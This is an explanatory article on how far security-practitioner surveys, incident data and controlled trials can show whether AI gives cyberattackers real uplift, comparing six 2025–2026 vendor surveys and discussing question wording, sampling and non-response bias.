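# How much practitioner surveys show about whether AI helps attackers

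## What the surveys measure and what misuse uplift means

In a practitioner perception survey, security staff or managers report what they believe or have noticed about attacks that use artificial intelligence (AI). Security companies and training bodies run such surveys regularly, and large majorities of respondents tend to say that AI is making attacks worse. Darktrace, which sells AI-based security software, surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, and 73% said that AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact on their organisation.

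Anyone who uses the 73% figure in a risk assessment has to ask how much of the impact would have happened without AI. Fraudsters and hackers did great damage long before chatbots existed, and a fraudster who now drafts emails with a chatbot may previously have copied them from a template. Misuse uplift is the difference in attackers' success, or in the harm they cause, between a world where they have a given AI system and the same world without it. The uplift could be large or zero and still be consistent with the 73% figure.

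### Worry, attack counts, prevalence and uplift

Surveys are well suited to measuring worry, but people can worry about attacks they have never encountered. Half of Darktrace's respondents named highly personalised phishing (fraudulent messages written for one particular victim) among their top concerns, and 40% named voice fraud with deepfakes, which are synthetic imitations of real people. Such worry can rise after a news story even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

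The number of attacks an organisation faces is a count over a stated period. In the same survey, 87% agreed that AI was significantly increasing the number of threats their security teams had to deal with. Respondents are better placed to judge whether threats have increased than whether AI is the reason. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review written with guidance from over 100 experts, point out that a recorded rise in attacks may reflect better detection as well as help from AI. For example, a company that installs a better email filter can detect more attacks even if it receives no more than before.

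Prevalence is the share of attacks in which the attacker used AI at any stage. The word can also refer to the share of organisations that have met at least one such attack. This second figure will usually be much higher, because an organisation that receives a thousand hostile emails a month is counted even if only one of them involved AI. High prevalence means that attackers have adopted a popular tool, but it doesn't show what the tool has changed.

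Uplift is the quantity that matters for deciding whether an AI system makes the world more dangerous, and it is the hardest to measure with a questionnaire. The closest item in Darktrace's survey is the statement that AI is significantly increasing "the sophistication and success rate of malware", and 87% of respondents agreed with it. Success rate is one component of uplift, but a respondent who had seen more sophisticated malware could reasonably have agreed without knowing how often it worked.

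Specialists also find it hard to infer uplift from prevalence. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations, but were uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because causal effects are difficult to establish.

### Uplift as a difference between two worlds

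For a single kind of harm over a stated period, the definition is a subtraction:

uplift = P(harm with AI) − P(harm without AI)

P stands for probability. The targets, their defences and the attackers' motives are the same in both terms, and only the attackers' access to AI changes. Misuse uplift can be zero, or negative if the AI wastes an attacker's time. It does not include what defenders gain from AI, so total harm could fall in a year when misuse uplift was positive, if defenders gained more than attackers did.

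Cybercrime consists of very many attacks, so expected harm is a more useful measure there than the probability of one event. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break it into four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

AI could raise any of the four factors. It could bring in people who had the motive but lacked the skill, let an existing gang automate its work and attack more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or let attackers reach larger and richer victims. Murray and colleagues express these changes as ratios. Their "volume uplift" is the number of attackers times attempts per attacker with AI, divided by the same product without it. Their "efficacy uplift" is the probability of success with AI divided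 by the probability without it. Ratios are easy to multiply, but they don't show the starting level, and doubling a very rare harm may matter less than a 5% rise in a common one.

The difference between these routes matters to defenders, who might see more attacks of the usual quality or see the usual number of attacks succeed more often. None of the four factors was the main driver of uplift in all nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled. Their numbers are estimates, mostly from a language model prompted to answer as various security specialists, and the team advises against relying on the exact values for decisions. Nine human experts also gave estimates for one of the scenarios, and they disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities of success.

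Risk thresholds have the same ambiguity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists as an open question how to treat uplift that accumulates across many novices, compared with uplift that lets a single attacker carry out one very large attack.

An assessor also has to define "without AI". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out when the company will add safeguards to its models, bases its cyberattack threshold on the additional expected harm compared with a baseline without generative AI. Amazon's equivalent, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, counts only uplift beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar comparison for models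 that anyone can download. They call the result marginal risk, the risk such models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search.

These baselines can lead to very different answers. Suppose attackers can choose among five equally capable chatbots. Removing one would change almost nothing, because its users would switch to another, but removing all five might change a lot. Google uses both comparisons. When it decides whether to release a particular model, it also considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. Survey questions are nearly always about AI in general, so even a perfectly accurate answer would be of limited help to a developer deciding about a single model.

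Uplift also depends on the attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, gives the example of a lone, low-skilled person with few resources who wants to cause a public disturbance. For that person, uplift might mean being able to complete a laboratory procedure with poor materials and no new equipment, while a well-funded state laboratory would gain nothing by that measure.

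Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, use the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change in performance from one model version to the next. Only the AI Safety Institute's usage is close to misuse uplift as defined here.

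### A worked example

In a hypothetical year without AI, 1,000 criminals each attempt one fraud, and 50 succeed. Every success does the same damage. The next two cases add AI in different ways.

In case A, 800 of the 1,000 attackers use AI to improve the wording of their messages, but 50 attempts succeed, the same number as before. In case B, none of the original attackers use AI. Twenty newcomers, who could not have attacked without it, make one attempt each, and 15 succeed.

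| | Without AI | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Attempts in which the attacker used AI | 0 | 800 | 20 |
| Prevalence of AI use | 0% | 80% | about 2% |
| Successful attacks | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Success rate per attempt | 5% | 5% | 6.4% |
| Uplift in successful attacks | – | 0 | 15 (30%) |

The case with 40 times the prevalence has no uplift. In the ratios that Murray and colleagues use, case B has a volume uplift of 1.02 and an efficacy uplift of about 1.27, which multiply to 1.30. The average success rate rose because the newcomers were unusually successful, not because any of the original attackers got better. If the newcomers had succeeded at the ordinary rate of 5%, their 20 attempts would have added one success, and uplift would have been 2%.

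Suppose that each organisation receives ten of these attempts at random, and that its staff recognise AI use perfectly. Practically every organisation would truthfully report an AI-enabled attack in case A, compared with about 18% in case B. Even a survey without errors would therefore show far more exposure in the harmless case than in the harmful one.

Prevalence puts a ceiling on uplift. If AI played no part in an attack, taking AI away could not have prevented it, so AI cannot have added more successes than the number of successful attacks that involved it. In case B, the ceiling and the true uplift are both 15. In case A, if the AI users succeeded at the same 5% rate as everyone else, the ceiling is 40 and the true uplift is zero. Good evidence that very few successful attacks involved AI would therefore rule out a large increase in their number. If most of them involved AI, the uplift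 could still be anywhere from zero to the ceiling.

Real attacks include both cases. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the rise in data and credential theft appeared limited and probably secondary to other causes. They added that some of the attackers would have been unlikely to act without AI. Those attackers are the newcomers of case B.

### What each kind of evidence can observe

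Surveys measure worry directly. Their data on attack counts and prevalence are second-hand reports, whose accuracy depends on whether respondents can notice an attack and tell that AI played a part in it. Their data on uplift are opinions, because a security manager can't compare the past year with the same year without AI.

Incident data are records of attacks that someone detected and then investigated or reported. They give a partial count of attacks and, where investigators find traces of AI, some information about how common its use is. Murray and colleagues explain that the count is partial because attackers publish little and mostly about their successes, victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and nobody can report an attack that went unnoticed. The missing failures make uplift especially hard to measure, because calculating a success rate requires counting all attempts.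 Rising totals don't establish uplift either, since the increase may have causes unrelated to AI.

AI developers' account records show how people used a developer's own models, including people it banned for preparing attacks. The use of AI is certain in these records, which is rarely true of incident data. But the developer doesn't see attacks made without its service, and it usually doesn't see what happened to the victim, so the records give a count of cases but not the total needed to calculate prevalence. The records also omit the use of models that run on an attacker's own computer. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developers of such models do not by default observe how people use them. Heavy use also does not amount to uplift. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, but that figure describes how the attacker divided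 the work, and a skilled group might have managed the same intrusion with more staff.

In a red-team study, experts, or models directed by experts, attempt harmful tasks to find out what AI makes possible. Such a study shows whether AI can provide the help that uplift would require. It doesn't directly observe any of the four quantities, and it leaves open whether real attackers would get that help or could have done without it.

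A controlled trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares their measured results. Of the five methods, only this one observes a version of both terms in the subtraction. Random assignment is essential because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who do not, and would then perform differently even without it. The comparison group usually keeps its ordinary tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, used 527 teams to test an unreleased model against internet access alone.

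That baseline is getting harder to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, warns that search engines now contain AI, and that participants in the comparison group may use commercial chatbots after hours. Both would tend to make a real uplift look smaller. A trial can measure how much better a given group performs a given task with AI, but the expected-harm formula also includes how many people would attempt the crime and how often, and those numbers have to come from evidence outside the laboratory.

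## What the main surveys asked and found

Six surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked security staff about AI-enabled attacks, and their headline results range from one in four to about nine in ten. Most of that spread comes from the questions, some of which measure worry or general belief while others measure something closer to prevalence.

### The six surveys

Companies that sell security products or advice sponsored all six surveys. Darktrace worked with AimPoint Group, a research firm, on the survey that produced the 73% figure. Most of the respondents held leadership roles, but the published shares by role add up to 112%, so the exact breakdown is uncertain.

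The SANS Institute trains and surveys security staff. Its *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 practitioners whose organisations were using AI or planning to. Security managers and directors were the largest group (14%), followed by administrators and analysts (13%), architects (11%) and analysts in security operations centres (10%). The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and Fortinet.

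CrowdStrike, a security software company, included questions about AI in its *State of Ransomware Survey*. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. For CrowdStrike, the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 1,100 senior decision-makers in IT or security, 600 of them in the United States.

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) announces the results of a Ponemon Institute study of organisations that had suffered a data breach. Its main AI figure is a share of breaches, whereas the other five surveys give shares of respondents.

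Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and GLG, a company that connects clients with paid experts, survey chief information security officers, the executives in charge of an organisation's security. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) gives the results of the March 2026 round.

The last of the six is CyberEdge Group's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* (2026). CyberEdge, a research and marketing firm that serves security vendors, developed the questionnaire with its sponsors, including Google Cloud Security and SentinelOne. Executives made up 40% of the respondents.

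| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Main result on AI-enabled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | October–November 2025 | 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries | 73% say AI-powered threats already have a significant impact |
| Bromiley (SANS) | Dates not given; report published July 2026 | 536 IT and security practitioners | 45% report confirmed attacks, another 33% suspected ones |
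| CrowdStrike | 19 June–17 July 2025 | 1,100 decision-makers in seven countries | 84% report a rise in incidents that they suspect involved AI |
| IBM | Covers breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | 602 breached organisations | One in four malicious breaches involved AI |
| BCG | March 2026 | 302 respondents to a survey of security chiefs | 89% report experiencing attacks, 35% a significant impact |
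| CyberEdge Group | November–December 2025 | 1,200 security professionals in 17 countries | 45.5% put evasive malware among their top AI concerns |

### Agreement with statements

Darktrace framed most of its questions about attackers as statements for respondents to agree or disagree with. *State of AI Cyber Security 2024* (2024), the first report in the series, asked whether AI-powered cyber threats "are already having a significant impact on my organization". The published answers range over four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral answer and no "don't know". In the 2026 round, 92% agreed that AI-powered threats were forcing them to upgrade their defences significantly, compared with 87% who agreed with the statements on malware and on the number of threats.

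Adding "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" hides how firmly people hold a view. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), 27% strongly agreed that AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact, and 47% somewhat agreed. People may choose "somewhat agree" because they are fairly sure the impact is significant or because they are certain it is modest.

Statements like these are prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection, and people with no information may still feel they should have an opinion. Survey designers can reduce the bias by offering balanced answer options, such as whether the number of threats has risen, fallen or stayed the same. They can also measure it by giving half the sample the opposite statement and comparing the results.

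Items worded as "AI is significantly increasing", such as the two with 87% agreement, are especially prone to inflated agreement. Each statement combines a cause, a direction and a size, so a respondent who has only noticed a busier year can agree to all three at once. Disagreeing may also feel awkward, because noticing threats is part of a security manager's job.

Darktrace's own results show signs that some respondents agreed with statements loosely. In 2026, 92% agreed that AI-powered threats were forcing significant upgrades, but only 73% agreed that those threats were having a significant impact, so at least 19% agreed with the first statement but not the second. Those answers are consistent, because a company can upgrade in anticipation. Two answers from the 2025 report are harder to reconcile. In that report, 45% agreed that their organisation was not adequately prepared for AI-powered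 threats, but 66% were significantly or extremely confident in their security team's ability to defend against them. At least 11% must have given both answers. Some of them may have trusted their team but not its tools. Others may have responded to the form of the question, agreeing with a negative statement and then choosing a high point on a confidence scale.

The crudest form of acquiescence cannot explain the majorities, however. Someone who agreed with every statement would also have agreed with the least popular one. In the 2025 report, 35.3% agreed that their organisation did not regard AI-powered threats as a separate issue from other threats, so at most 35.3% can have agreed with everything. Suppose that all of them did. Agreement about significant impact among the remaining respondents would be

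(73.6 − 35.3) / (100 − 35.3) ≈ 59%

which is lower than the published 74% but still a majority. A subtler bias has no such limit. People may agree only with statements that sound plausible, and "AI is making malware worse" sounds plausible to almost everyone. Detecting that would take a split sample, and Darktrace did not report one.

Several of CrowdStrike's results are also general beliefs. In its survey, 87% of respondents considered AI-generated social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or money) more convincing than traditional methods, and 82% believed that generative AI made phishing emails harder to identify, even for well-trained employees. A respondent could hold both beliefs without ever having received an AI-written email. The same applies to the 95% in the SANS survey who believed that attackers were using AI. They are almost certainly right about attackers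 somewhere in the world, but their answer contains little information about their own organisations.

### Worry

CyberEdge Group asked "What AI-enabled threats are most concerning for your organization?" and let respondents choose up to four from a list of seven. Adaptive and evasive malware, which changes its behaviour to avoid detection, came first at 45.5%. Improved attacks on passwords followed at 43.1%, and deepfake voice and video impersonation came last at 37.1%.

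Much of the order in this ranking could be due to chance. The seven percentages add up to about 281%, so the average respondent ticked 2.8 boxes. If everyone had ticked boxes at random, each threat would have received about 40%. The actual results are all within six points of that, and CyberEdge puts its margin of error at three points. Respondents may have been worried about AI in general without distinguishing much between threats, or different organisations may have had strong but different worries that evened out in the total.

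Darktrace's list produced a clearer order. Personalised phishing came first at 50%, followed by automated scanning for software weaknesses at 45%, and only 22% chose employees misusing their access with help from generative AI. Phishing emails tied for third place in CyberEdge's list, at 39.7%, even though the two surveys ran at almost the same time. The results probably differ because Darktrace had a single option for personalised phishing, whereas CyberEdge separated "more effective phishing emails" from improved targeting of employees with data taken from social media. People worried about personalised phishing could choose either of CyberEdge's options or both, which split their responses.

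National differences in worry need even more caution. In CrowdStrike's survey, 57% of French respondents were concerned about AI-enabled threats overall, compared with 45% on average, but only 75 French people took part. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

### Reported experience and claimed impact

Questions about what happened at the respondent's own organisation come closer to measuring prevalence. In the SANS survey, 45% of respondents reported confirmed AI-enabled attacks in the past year and 33% reported suspected ones. Bromiley adds these to get 78%, but more than two-fifths of that group only suspected an attack. He doesn't explain what counted as confirmation, and two people with the same evidence could have given different answers.

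SANS also asked, "What AI-enabled attack techniques have you observed or experienced?" Deepfakes were the most common answer at 45%, followed by AI-assisted exploitation of software weaknesses and AI-generated phishing at 44% each. The category was broad enough to include "adversarial attacks on AI models", which 42% selected. An attacker can manipulate a company's chatbot without using any AI, and such an attack does not meet the definition of an AI-enabled attack used here.

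Every named technique received between 39% and 45%, except AI-generated malware, which received 19%. Bromiley reads this even spread as a sign that attackers are using AI throughout an attack. The same pattern would appear if respondents ticked the kinds of attack they had faced during the year and assumed AI was involved in most of them.

BCG asked respondents "Which AI-related cybersecurity threats has your organization experienced" and had them rate the impact of each. 89% reported AI-enabled attacks in the previous 12 months. That figure includes 35% who described a significant operational or financial impact from at least one threat, 44% whose worst impact was moderate, and 10% who reported only insignificant effects. The list of threats also included employees leaking data to AI tools and using AI without approval, which are real security problems but don't involve an attacker.

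In CrowdStrike's survey, 84% of respondents reported a "measurable increase" in phishing or credential theft (stealing passwords and other login details) that they suspected attackers had carried out with help from AI. A company can measure a rise in phishing by counting reports, but CrowdStrike describes AI's role in the increase only as suspected.

IBM reports that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, mostly for deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), deepfakes made up nearly half of these AI cases, or roughly one in eight malicious breaches. CyberEdge suggests that deepfakes came last in its list of worries because attacks with them were still relatively rare. Both could be right if deepfakes are rare among all attacks but common among those that end in a breach.

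### Why similar questions get different answers

SANS and BCG found that 78% and 89% of organisations had met AI-enabled attacks, while IBM found AI in only a quarter of malicious breaches. The period doesn't explain the gap, since BCG's 12 months and IBM's are almost the same. The denominator explains much of it. If AI plays a part in a fraction *p* of incidents, and an organisation has *n* incidents in a year, the probability that it meets AI at least once is

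P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 25%, the probability is 76% after five incidents and 90% after eight. An AI share of one in four can therefore produce figures like those from SANS and BCG after a handful of incidents, assuming the incidents are independent and equally likely to involve AI.

Most organisations face far more than eight attacks a year if blocked emails count. At *p* = 25%, nearly all of them would then have faced an attack that used AI, and SANS's 78% would look low. Either many respondents fail to notice AI, or they count only serious incidents, or AI is less common in ordinary attacks than in breaches. It is not possible to tell from the published figures which of these explanations is right.

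IBM reports its global figure with two different denominators. *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) gives it as more than one in four organisations, while elsewhere IBM gives it as one in four malicious breaches. Every organisation in IBM's study had suffered a breach, but organisations did not have to be victims to take part in SANS's survey, so even IBM's share of organisations is not comparable with SANS's.

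Some questions also cover different periods. SANS and BCG asked about the past year, but Darktrace's statement that AI-powered threats are "already" having an impact sets no time limit. Someone whose company lost money to a deepfake call two years earlier could agree with it.

The choice of answers can account for an even larger gap. Darktrace found that 73% of respondents were seeing a significant impact, more than double BCG's 35%. BCG's scale included "moderate" and "insignificant", and it described a significant impact as operational or financial. Darktrace's respondents could only agree or disagree, so people with a moderate problem had to choose "somewhat agree", and "impact" could have included extra spending, staff training or time in meetings. Adding BCG's moderate group to its significant group gives 79%, close to Darktrace's figure. In Darktrace's 2025 report, 27% strongly agreed,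 which is also near BCG's 35%, although the surveys were 18 months apart and the comparison is rough.

Malware shows how much the quantity being measured can change the result for a single threat:

| Quantity | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that AI is significantly raising malware's sophistication and success rate | Darktrace | 87% |
| Adaptive and evasive malware among the top AI concerns | CyberEdge Group | 45.5% |
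| AI-generated malware observed or experienced | Bromiley | 19% |

The three answers are compatible, because one person could believe that AI is improving malware generally, worry about it, and never have seen an example. AI can also improve malware that a human wrote, which some respondents may not have counted as AI-generated. The 19% figure is the most relevant to a risk assessment because it concerns events at the respondents' own organisations, though it doesn't measure how many of those events AI caused.

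### Trends within a series

Comparing one survey with its own earlier rounds avoids many of these problems. If respondents' tendency to agree adds ten points to the result every year, it doesn't affect the change from one year to the next. This no longer holds if the sample or the question changes, or if respondents start to understand the same words differently.

Darktrace has asked about preparedness three times. *State of AI Cyber Security 2024* gives the statement that, with its current capabilities, "my organization is not adequately prepared to defend against AI-powered threats and attacks". Agreement was 60% in the 2024 report, 45% in 2025 and 46% in 2026. The first two surveys took place in January and September 2024, so nearly all of the change happened within eight months. The one-point rise over the following year is too small to mean anything.

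Organisations may have become better prepared in those eight months, by buying tools or training staff, but they may also have become less frightened. Generative AI was still new to many companies in January 2024, and some respondents may have expected attacks that turned out to be fewer or different from what they feared. Either change would make respondents less likely to say they were "not adequately prepared", so their answers can't be used to separate better defences from a less alarming threat.

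The overall drop may also reflect a change in the sample. In the first round, agreement was 80% in the Asia-Pacific region and 46% in Latin America, so shifting 15% of the sample from Asia-Pacific to Latin America would have lowered the overall figure by about five points. But agreement within Asia-Pacific also fell, to 58% in the second round, so the regional mix can't be the whole explanation. The mix of countries or job roles within Asia-Pacific may have changed too.

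The 2025 report overstates the improvement. It gives the previous year's share as 72%, but in the 2024 report that figure covers only security administrators. Using it produces a fall of 27 points, nearly twice the real one. The 2025 report's chart also labels as "somewhat prepared" the 37% who somewhat agreed that they were not adequately prepared, although the accompanying text counts them as unprepared.

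Reported preparedness was flat between the second and third rounds, but ratings of the obstacles to defending against AI-powered threats rose. Respondents rated how much each obstacle hindered them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average increased for all seven obstacles that appeared in both rounds. Insufficient knowledge of AI rose from 3.06 to 3.26, and lack of recognition by management from 2.61 to 2.95. Because all seven ratings rose while preparedness stayed flat, a change in the sample or in how respondents used the scale is at least as likely an explanation as seven separate deteriorations.

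The share of respondents reporting a significant impact barely changed, from 74% in both January and September 2024 to 73% in late 2025, although AI systems became far more capable over that period. Attackers may have gained little from the improvement, or defenders may have kept pace. The question may also have failed to capture an increase, because a respondent who agreed in January 2024 had no way to report two years later that the impact had doubled.

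Results for one group can show a trend that the whole sample does not. Security Today's *78 Percent of CISOs Seeing Significant Impact from AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2025) reports that agreement among security chiefs rose 5% from 2024. Agreement across all respondents stayed at 74%, so either agreement among the others must have fallen slightly or the mix of roles changed. Only 65% of security operations practitioners agreed in that round.

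In the SANS series, concern about AI-powered phishing fell from 83% in 2025 to 66% in 2026, and concern about deepfakes fell from 73% to 61%. Bromiley thinks that these threats probably became part of daily work, and that a team that deals with AI phishing every week answers a question about worries differently from one that is waiting for it. This is plausible, and SANS could test it by checking whether respondents who had observed AI phishing were less concerned than those who had not. Without that comparison, the fall fits equally well with attacks having proved less harmful than people had feared.

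The questions may also have differed. SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 AI Survey* (2025) describes the 83% as concern about "highly personalized AI-driven social engineering attacks", a category that includes fraudulent phone calls as well as phishing. A narrower label would lower the figure even if people were just as concerned. It would not explain the 12-point fall for deepfakes, which both reports describe in the same way. The technology sector's share of respondents also grew from 15% to 24%, while government's shrank from 14% to 8%. If people in technology companies worry less about AI, this shift explains some of the decline.

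CyberEdge found in late 2025 that phishing had overtaken malware as the type of cyberthreat that most concerned respondents, though its question did not single out AI. The two series therefore can't support a general claim that security staff have stopped worrying about phishing.

In IBM's series, the share of malicious breaches involving AI grew by 56% in a year, which implies a rise from about 16% to 25%. Attackers may have used AI more often, or breached organisations may have become more inclined to conclude that they had. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) presents the 56% as an increase in AI-driven attacks, but the share can rise even if the number of such attacks falls. For example, if 160 of 1,000 breaches involved AI in one year and 150 of 600 did in the next, the share would rise by 56%.

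### Whether any survey asks about uplift

None of the six surveys published an estimate of misuse uplift. Such an estimate would require respondents to say how many of the past year's successful attacks would have failed or never happened if the attackers had not had AI.

Apart from Darktrace's malware statement, CrowdStrike's item on social engineering comes closest to estimating uplift. It compares AI-generated methods with traditional ones, as an uplift estimate must, but a message that seems more convincing to a security manager may not deceive more employees. Even if it did, the result would cover only one factor in expected harm, not the number of attackers or the damage per successful attack.

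IBM's cost figures look more like a measurement. AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches. The difference of about $1 million doesn't measure the harm that AI added, because the two groups had different victims. AI-driven attacks were most concentrated in financial services and energy, where the average breach cost $6.3 million and $5.2 million respectively. Breaches in those sectors would have been expensive without AI too. There is also some doubt about the $6 million, because *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* gives the same amount as the average cost of a model inversion attack, in which someone extracts training data from an AI model. Such an attack targets AI but doesn't necessarily use it.

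A more useful survey would ask for things organisations can count, such as how many fraudulent payments they made or how many accounts attackers took over, and would repeat the questions every year without mentioning AI. CyberEdge has one question of this type, which asks respondents to estimate how many times a successful cyberattack compromised their organisation's network in the past 12 months. The share reporting at least one fell from 81.6% to 80.7% in the latest round, and among those organisations the share reporting six or more rose from 28.7% to 30.4%. CyberEdge Group concludes that new threats and better defences almost exactly offset each other, but the numbers would look the same if neither had changed much.

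## Who answers the surveys

In CrowdStrike's survey, which covered ransomware as well as AI, 78% of respondents said their organisation had experienced a ransomware attack in the past year. A few months later, a British government survey put the figure at 1% of businesses. The two surveys recruited their respondents in very different ways, and most published figures on AI-enabled attacks come from surveys more like CrowdStrike's.

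### From a population to a set of answers

A survey should describe a population, such as all UK businesses with employees. Researchers choose whom to contact from a sampling frame, which is a list of the population's members, so nobody missing from the list can take part. They then screen out people who don't qualify and collect answers from those who agree to take part.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, divide the resulting error into three parts:

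survey error = sampling error + non-response error + response error

Sampling error is the difference between the population and the people contacted. Non-response error is the difference between the people contacted and those who answered. Response error is the difference between what those people reported and the truth about them. Choosing people at random deals only with sampling error.

Screening can change the population that a survey describes. SANS's respondents all came from organisations that were using AI or planning to. In the British survey, only 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, so a similar screen would remove about seven in ten of them. It would remove a smaller share of the organisations that employ security staff, because these tend to be larger, and 45% of large British businesses had already adopted AI tools.

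The screen probably raises the number of AI-enabled attacks that respondents report. An organisation with its own AI models can suffer attacks on them, which SANS counted as AI-enabled. Staff who work with AI every day may also be quicker to suspect that an attacker used it. SANS didn't publish answers from organisations without AI plans, so the effect can't be measured. Bromiley writes that adversarial AI is "already inside 78% of organizations", but that figure includes suspected attacks and covers only organisations that were using AI or planning to.

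Non-response does the most damage when the decision to answer depends on the subject of the survey. Someone whose company has just recovered from ransomware may be keen to answer questions about it, or may have been told by a lawyer not to. If *V* is the true share of victims, the share that appears in the results is

*V* × victims' response rate / (*V* × victims' response rate + (1 − *V*) × non-victims' response rate)

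Florêncio and Herley give the example of a survey that half of victims answer, but only 10% of other people do. If 5% of the population were victims, victims would make up 21% of the respondents, even if everyone told the truth.

### What a margin of error leaves out

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for payment. It has no sampling frame in the ordinary sense. Most of the population never joined, so they could not be selected, and nobody knows how those who joined differ from the rest.

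Surveys often come with a margin of error, which for a simple random sample is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. With 1,100 respondents and a result of 78%, it is 2.4 percentage points. If researchers drew many random samples of that size, about 95% of the results would fall within roughly that distance of the true value.

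The formula does not account for who joined the panel or who chose to answer. If 54% of organisations were victims, but victims were three times as likely to take part, the survey would show 78%, with the same margin of 2.4 points but an actual error of 24 points. Increasing the sample to 100,000 would shrink the margin to about a quarter of a point, but the error would still be 24 points. CyberEdge's three-point margin is what the formula gives for 1,200 respondents, so it also covers only chance variation.

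Researchers can weight a panel so that its mix of countries, industries and company sizes matches the population. This helps if those characteristics explain why panel members differ from the population, but not if companies with a recent attack were more likely to respond than others of the same size and industry.

### A random sample of British businesses

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs its survey with the Home Office. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, along with charities and educational institutions. Ipsos drew about 60,000 businesses at random from a commercial database compiled from public directories, company records and telephone calls, deliberately oversampling larger firms. It used 29,240 of them.

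Interviewers called each business at least seven times unless they got an interview, a refusal or evidence that it was ineligible. They asked for the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security. Of the 2,112 interviews, 96% took place by telephone. Large businesses made up 7% of the interviews but 1% of the weighted results, in line with their share of the business population.

Of the businesses in the sample Ipsos used, 7% completed an interview, or 13% after adjusting for unusable numbers and ineligible firms, compared with an adjusted 27% in the 2020 survey. Even a random sample can give a very inaccurate result when so few respond. Of the businesses interviewed, 43% reported a breach or attack. If none of the 87% that didn't take part had experienced one, the true figure would be about 6%, and if all of them had, it would be about 93%. Neither extreme is plausible, but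 the published margin of error, at most 2.6 points, doesn't account for this uncertainty.

DSIT responds that a low response rate only creates the potential for bias, and that earlier research, mostly on consumer surveys, often found little correlation between response rates and bias. Businesses may behave differently from consumers. The survey's real advantage is that readers can examine its weaknesses, because Ipsos knows the size, sector and region of the firms that didn't answer, and anyone can calculate how much those firms would have to differ from respondents to overturn a result. CrowdStrike doesn't report how Vanson Bourne recruited its respondents or how many people declined, so readers can't do the same calculation for its survey.

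DSIT also notes that businesses can report only the attacks they have detected, and that some may hide an embarrassing incident or refuse to take part because of one. Both problems would make the survey's figures too low, although DSIT has no direct evidence that businesses held back. It adds that the survey gives limited insight into sophisticated attacks on large companies, because 97% of the businesses in the population have fewer than 50 employees.

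DSIT distrusts other surveys mainly because of who they cover. Many include only larger organisations with specialist staff, spread their sample over several countries so that few respondents are British, or use online-only or partly representative samples. The government's own surveys from 2012 to 2015 had similar faults, since respondents selected themselves online and the sample leaned towards large businesses. DSIT considers comparisons with those years impossible. But a survey of large companies could still be accurate about large companies, so these objections alone don't show that CrowdStrike's 78% is wrong.

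### Ransomware at 1% and 78%

| | DSIT | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | August–December 2025 | June–July 2025 |
| Organisations | UK businesses with employees | Public and private organisations with at least 250 employees in seven countries |
| Respondents | 2,112, including 155 from large businesses | 1,100, including 100 in the UK |
| Recruitment | Random selection from a business database | Not described |
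| Ransomware in the past 12 months | 1% (7% of large businesses) | 78% |

The British figure had fallen from 3% in each of the previous two years. DSIT defines a large business as one with 250 or more employees, which is also CrowdStrike's minimum, so its results for large businesses can show how much of the gap comes from company size. Of those businesses, 7% reported ransomware, which narrows the gap from 77 percentage points to 71.

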